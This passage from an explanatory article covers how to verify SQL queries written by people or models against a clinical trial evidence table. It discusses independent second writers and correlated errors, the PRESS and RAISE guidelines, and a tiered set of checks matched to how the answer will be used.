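A second person or model can write another query for the same question without seeing the first. The two writers then compare the records returned, not the SQL. If only the second query accepts both "Renal cell" and "RCC", the results differ by trial C, and someone can read that trial's record to decide which query is right.

Agreement between two writers is weaker evidence when both can make the same mistake. Suppose each overlooks "RCC" 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it only 4% of the time. But if the second writer overlooks it in 80% of the cases where the first does, both will overlook it 16% of the time.

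Such shared mistakes are likely when the question is ambiguous or the table uses an unexpected label. Ning and colleagues found that text-to-SQL models with different designs and overall accuracy all often made certain types of error. The models they tested are old, but current ones may also share weaknesses.

The second writer should work from the clinician's original wording, not the first system's list of conditions. If both use the same aliases or approved examples, an omission in them can affect both queries. The best second writer is probably someone who helped to build the table. Choosing a human isn't enough, since 36% of the human-written answers in Ipeirotis and Zheng's study were wrong.

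### What review organisations require

Medical librarians already review each other's literature searches. The main guideline is PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies), last updated in 2015. Ideally, they do this before the search runs, because correcting a published search can be very expensive. MacFarlane and colleagues note that PRESS leaves many questions open and relies on subjective judgement.

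Its scope is literature searching, but the errors that MacFarlane and colleagues describe in published searches have close equivalents in SQL:

| type of error | in a literature search | in a query to an evidence table |
|---|---|---|
| strategic | the searcher doesn't translate the search correctly for another database | the query uses labels from a different table |
| tactical | a misspelling or missing synonym | "PD-1" instead of "PD1", or no "RCC" |
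| logical | OR where the search needs AND | the same mistake between two conditions |

Even experienced searchers make these errors, which is a good argument for giving SQL queries a similar review.

The main guidance on AI is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). According to a presentation for the US National Academies, the first version appeared in September 2024. A second version followed in summer 2025 as three papers, which cover recommendations for different roles, building and evaluating AI tools, and selecting and using them. The RAISE team has since updated the guidance twice and submitted it to a journal.

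Four organisations have backed RAISE in a joint position statement: Cochrane, JBI, the Campbell Collaboration and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) published it in the journals of all four. Its main requirements for people who write evidence syntheses, such as systematic reviews, are:

- The authors remain responsible for the whole synthesis, including any use of AI.
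- They must show that AI does not compromise the quality of their methods.
- A person must oversee the AI's work.
- The authors must report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", with its name, version, date and purpose.
- They should also describe any steps they took to verify its output.

The statement does not mention SQL or questions put to evidence tables, so whether it applies depends on the purpose of the query. If reviewers use a generated query to choose trials for a meta-analysis, they are using the model to help decide which studies are eligible. The statement lists this as a judgement that authors should declare. A clinician who queries a finished table is not writing a synthesis, so these requirements don't apply directly.

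The statement also sets no minimum accuracy. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, July 2025) reports a survey of 92 people with an interest or experience in the field. The paper calls how correct a synthesis with AI should aim to be "an area of uncertainty".

### Matching the checks to the use

Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues advise authors to consider who will use a synthesis and how much risk of error is acceptable. It makes sense to consider the same things when checking a query. Each row below adds to the checks in the rows above it.

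| use of the answer | checks to add |
|---|---|
| exploring the table | compare the conditions with the question and read the returned records |
| planning a trial or advising a colleague | list the stored values, remove each condition and look for known trials |
| publishing a count | have a second person write a query independently, and save both queries with a copy of the table |
| selecting trials for a meta-analysis or guideline | have two people read the relevant fields of every record independently and resolve any differences |

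An empty answer needs the second row of checks even when someone is only exploring, because it gives the clinician no records to read.

IOTOX has only 159 records, so reading all of them is feasible. For the kidney cancer question, each reader would read four fields per record, or 636 entries. That is a modest amount of work for a guideline that could affect many patients. The readers can then use the query to check for records they overlooked.
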